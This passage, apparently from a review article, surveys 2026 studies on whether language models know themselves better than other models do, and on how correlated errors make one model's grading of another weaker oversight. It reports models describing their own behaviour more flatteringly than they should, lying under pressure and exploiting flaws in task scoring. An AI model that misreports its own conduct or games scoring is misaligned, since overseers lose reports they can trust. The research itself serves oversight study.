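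Models can also explain their decisions in words. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether such explanations help others to predict a model. In one task, a model judged from a short description whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. A second model then predicted what the first would say about a slightly different patient, both with and without the explanation. The researchers calculated what share of the predictor's errors the explanation removed:

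(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the explanation has removed a third of the errors.

The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Across the five families, the models' own explanations removed 30% to 36% of errors, and the substitutes removed 28% to 33%. The models' own explanations did better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, a statistically clear difference in every family. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves.

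The advantage is real but small. For a predictor that would otherwise be wrong 30% of the time, removing another 3% of its errors means about one more correct prediction in a hundred. Most of the benefit came from having any sensible explanation of the answer. The substitute explanations also all came from models in other families, so the experiment again can't show whether the advantage comes from self-access or similarity. An explanation from a model that differed only in its random seed might have helped just as much.

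### Predicting how a model will behave

Other studies from 2026 found no advantage for self-prediction. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for surprising behaviour in ordinary requests and tested what caused it. One request had Google's Gemma explain code containing a function with inputs named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma misstated the range of numbers the function produces. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts, so the names apparently caused the error.

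The researchers used thousands of such experiments to train Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether a change to a request would change a model's behaviour. Each model trained on about 24,000 examples of its own behaviour, and separately on the same number of examples of the other's. The two models were equally good at predicting Qwen's behaviour, and equally good at predicting Llama's. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, had no such training and saw only the conversation and the proposed change, but it did about as well as the trained models or slightly better. A capable modeller may therefore not need to resemble the target or have much experience of it.

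In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) studied broader tendencies in 12 models, using nine sets of tests for behaviours such as lying under pressure and exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. In one set, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, with separate results for each academic subject. They then compared several ways of predicting which situations would bring out each behaviour most.

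| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given a record of its own behaviour | 0.19 |
| An outside analyst (Claude Sonnet 4), given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
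| Other models' answers about themselves, shown the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' actual behaviour | 0.53 |

The outside analyst made better use of a model's record than the model itself did. Models also predicted their own behaviour no better from their own record than from another model's. The only reliable effect of asking a model about itself was more flattering answers, with models reporting less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

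The figure of 0.35 overstates how well any single model predicts another, because it comes from averaging several models' answers, which cancels out some of their errors. In a fairer comparison, Blandfort and Pawar checked each model's answers separately against its own behaviour and against other models' behaviour. The correlation was 0.27 for its own behaviour and 0.25 for other models', so models predicted themselves barely better than they predicted others.

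Models can't show self-knowledge about behaviour that they all share. But in tests of whether AI agents follow the policies they are given, up to about 97% of the reliable variation in behaviour was specific to the individual model, and models' answers about themselves were still only weakly related to what they did. The task may have been too hard, because the models saw only the start of long interactions.

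Blandfort and Pawar compared models of different strength, but did not sort them by how closely related they were. Answers from the most advanced models fitted smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. In line with the theory-theory account, the researchers conclude that advanced models have a better general theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about AI assistants.

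### Why the studies disagree

Differences between the tasks could explain much of the conflict. To give the second letter of its answer, a model only needs to start producing that answer internally. But a model dealing with one question may have no internal representation of how often it gives way to users across hundreds of conversations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that training can therefore teach a model to report facts like the letter by drawing on its own internal processing, but can teach it facts like the rate only as stored information, which another model could learn equally well. This information also goes out of date, because the training changes how the model behaves.

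This doesn't explain everything, because Li and colleagues found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models in a narrower task, predicting whether removing a hint would change an answer. Karvonen and colleagues, who point this out, suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or that a model has to learn how the target generally behaves before it can use any inside information, which would take more examples in a varied task than in a narrow one.

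Some of a model's apparent self-knowledge may not depend on access to its internal activity. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which models saw sentences sorted into two groups according to the models' own internal activity, then predicted the group of new sentences. Simple classifiers that saw only the words of each sentence did at least as well. When the researchers made the groups unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always choosing the larger group.

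*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that models can detect their own states. Lindsey inserted activity associated with a concept into Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. Singh and colleagues reply that a model might only detect that something is unusual. The four freely available models they tested often reported an injection when nothing had been injected and the prompt was just odd. They could not test the Claude models in this way.

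*Agentic Large Language Models* calls the evidence on privileged access mixed, and Barez and colleagues conclude that such access is possible for certain tasks but neither universal nor reliable. There is even less evidence on similarity. Most studies compare a model with unrelated models and leave out the closely related ones needed to separate the effect of similarity from that of privileged access. Researchers could repeat Binder's experiment with five predictors, one from each of Song and colleagues' grades of similarity, all trained on the same record of one model's answers. If similarity matters, a model that differs from the target only in its seed should predict the target almost as accurately as the target predicts itself.

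### When likeness hides mistakes

Developers increasingly use one model to check whether another's answers are right, which is a different task from predicting those answers. Similarity makes these checks less reliable, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose a judge and a candidate each answer 80% of a set of questions correctly, and each question has one right answer and three wrong ones. The judge marks the candidate's answer correct whenever it matches its own. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%, and they give the same wrong answer on a third of that 4%. In a second case, both are wrong on 15% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those. The table compares these cases with a judge that grades an exact copy of itself.

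| Relation between judge and candidate | Answers passed | Passed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes | 65% | 98% |
| Overlapping mistakes | 84% | 89% |
| Identical mistakes | 100% | 80% |

All three candidates are equally good, but the judge gives higher grades to those more like itself. The percentage of answers it passes is also how often it would correctly predict the candidate's answer by giving its own. Greater overlap therefore makes projection more accurate, but it also makes the judge's approval weaker evidence that an answer is true. When the candidate is a copy of the judge, approval adds no information.

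Different language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same design had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

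In newer work, Blandfort and Pawar found that models mostly struggled with the same academic subjects. A given model's accuracy in each subject had a correlation of 0.83 with the average accuracy of other models. The correlation was 0.89 for exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Models that find the same subjects hard don't necessarily give the same wrong answers, but a model judging another is more likely to be weak where it is most needed.

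In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues tested whether similarity between models affects how one grades another. Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right. If each is right 90% of the time on questions with two options, they agree on 82% of them even if their mistakes are unrelated. Goel's team therefore measured similarity as agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them in this sense.

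An older paper, *Silico-centric Theory of Mind* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2024), tested the extreme case, in which every model is a copy. GPT-4 Turbo was told that a copy of it was about to take a test of understanding fictional characters' thoughts, and was asked to write instructions only if the copy would benefit from them. GPT-4 Turbo gets almost everything right on this test without help, but it wrote instructions in all 250 trials. These were slightly longer on average than when it had not been told that the test-taker was a copy. It may have written them because it was trained to be helpful, rather than because it misjudged the copy's abilities. But another copy, asked to act as an independent referee, agreed that the instructions were needed.

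A referee from another company might be more independent, but this advantage may be shrinking. Kim's and Goel's teams both found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.
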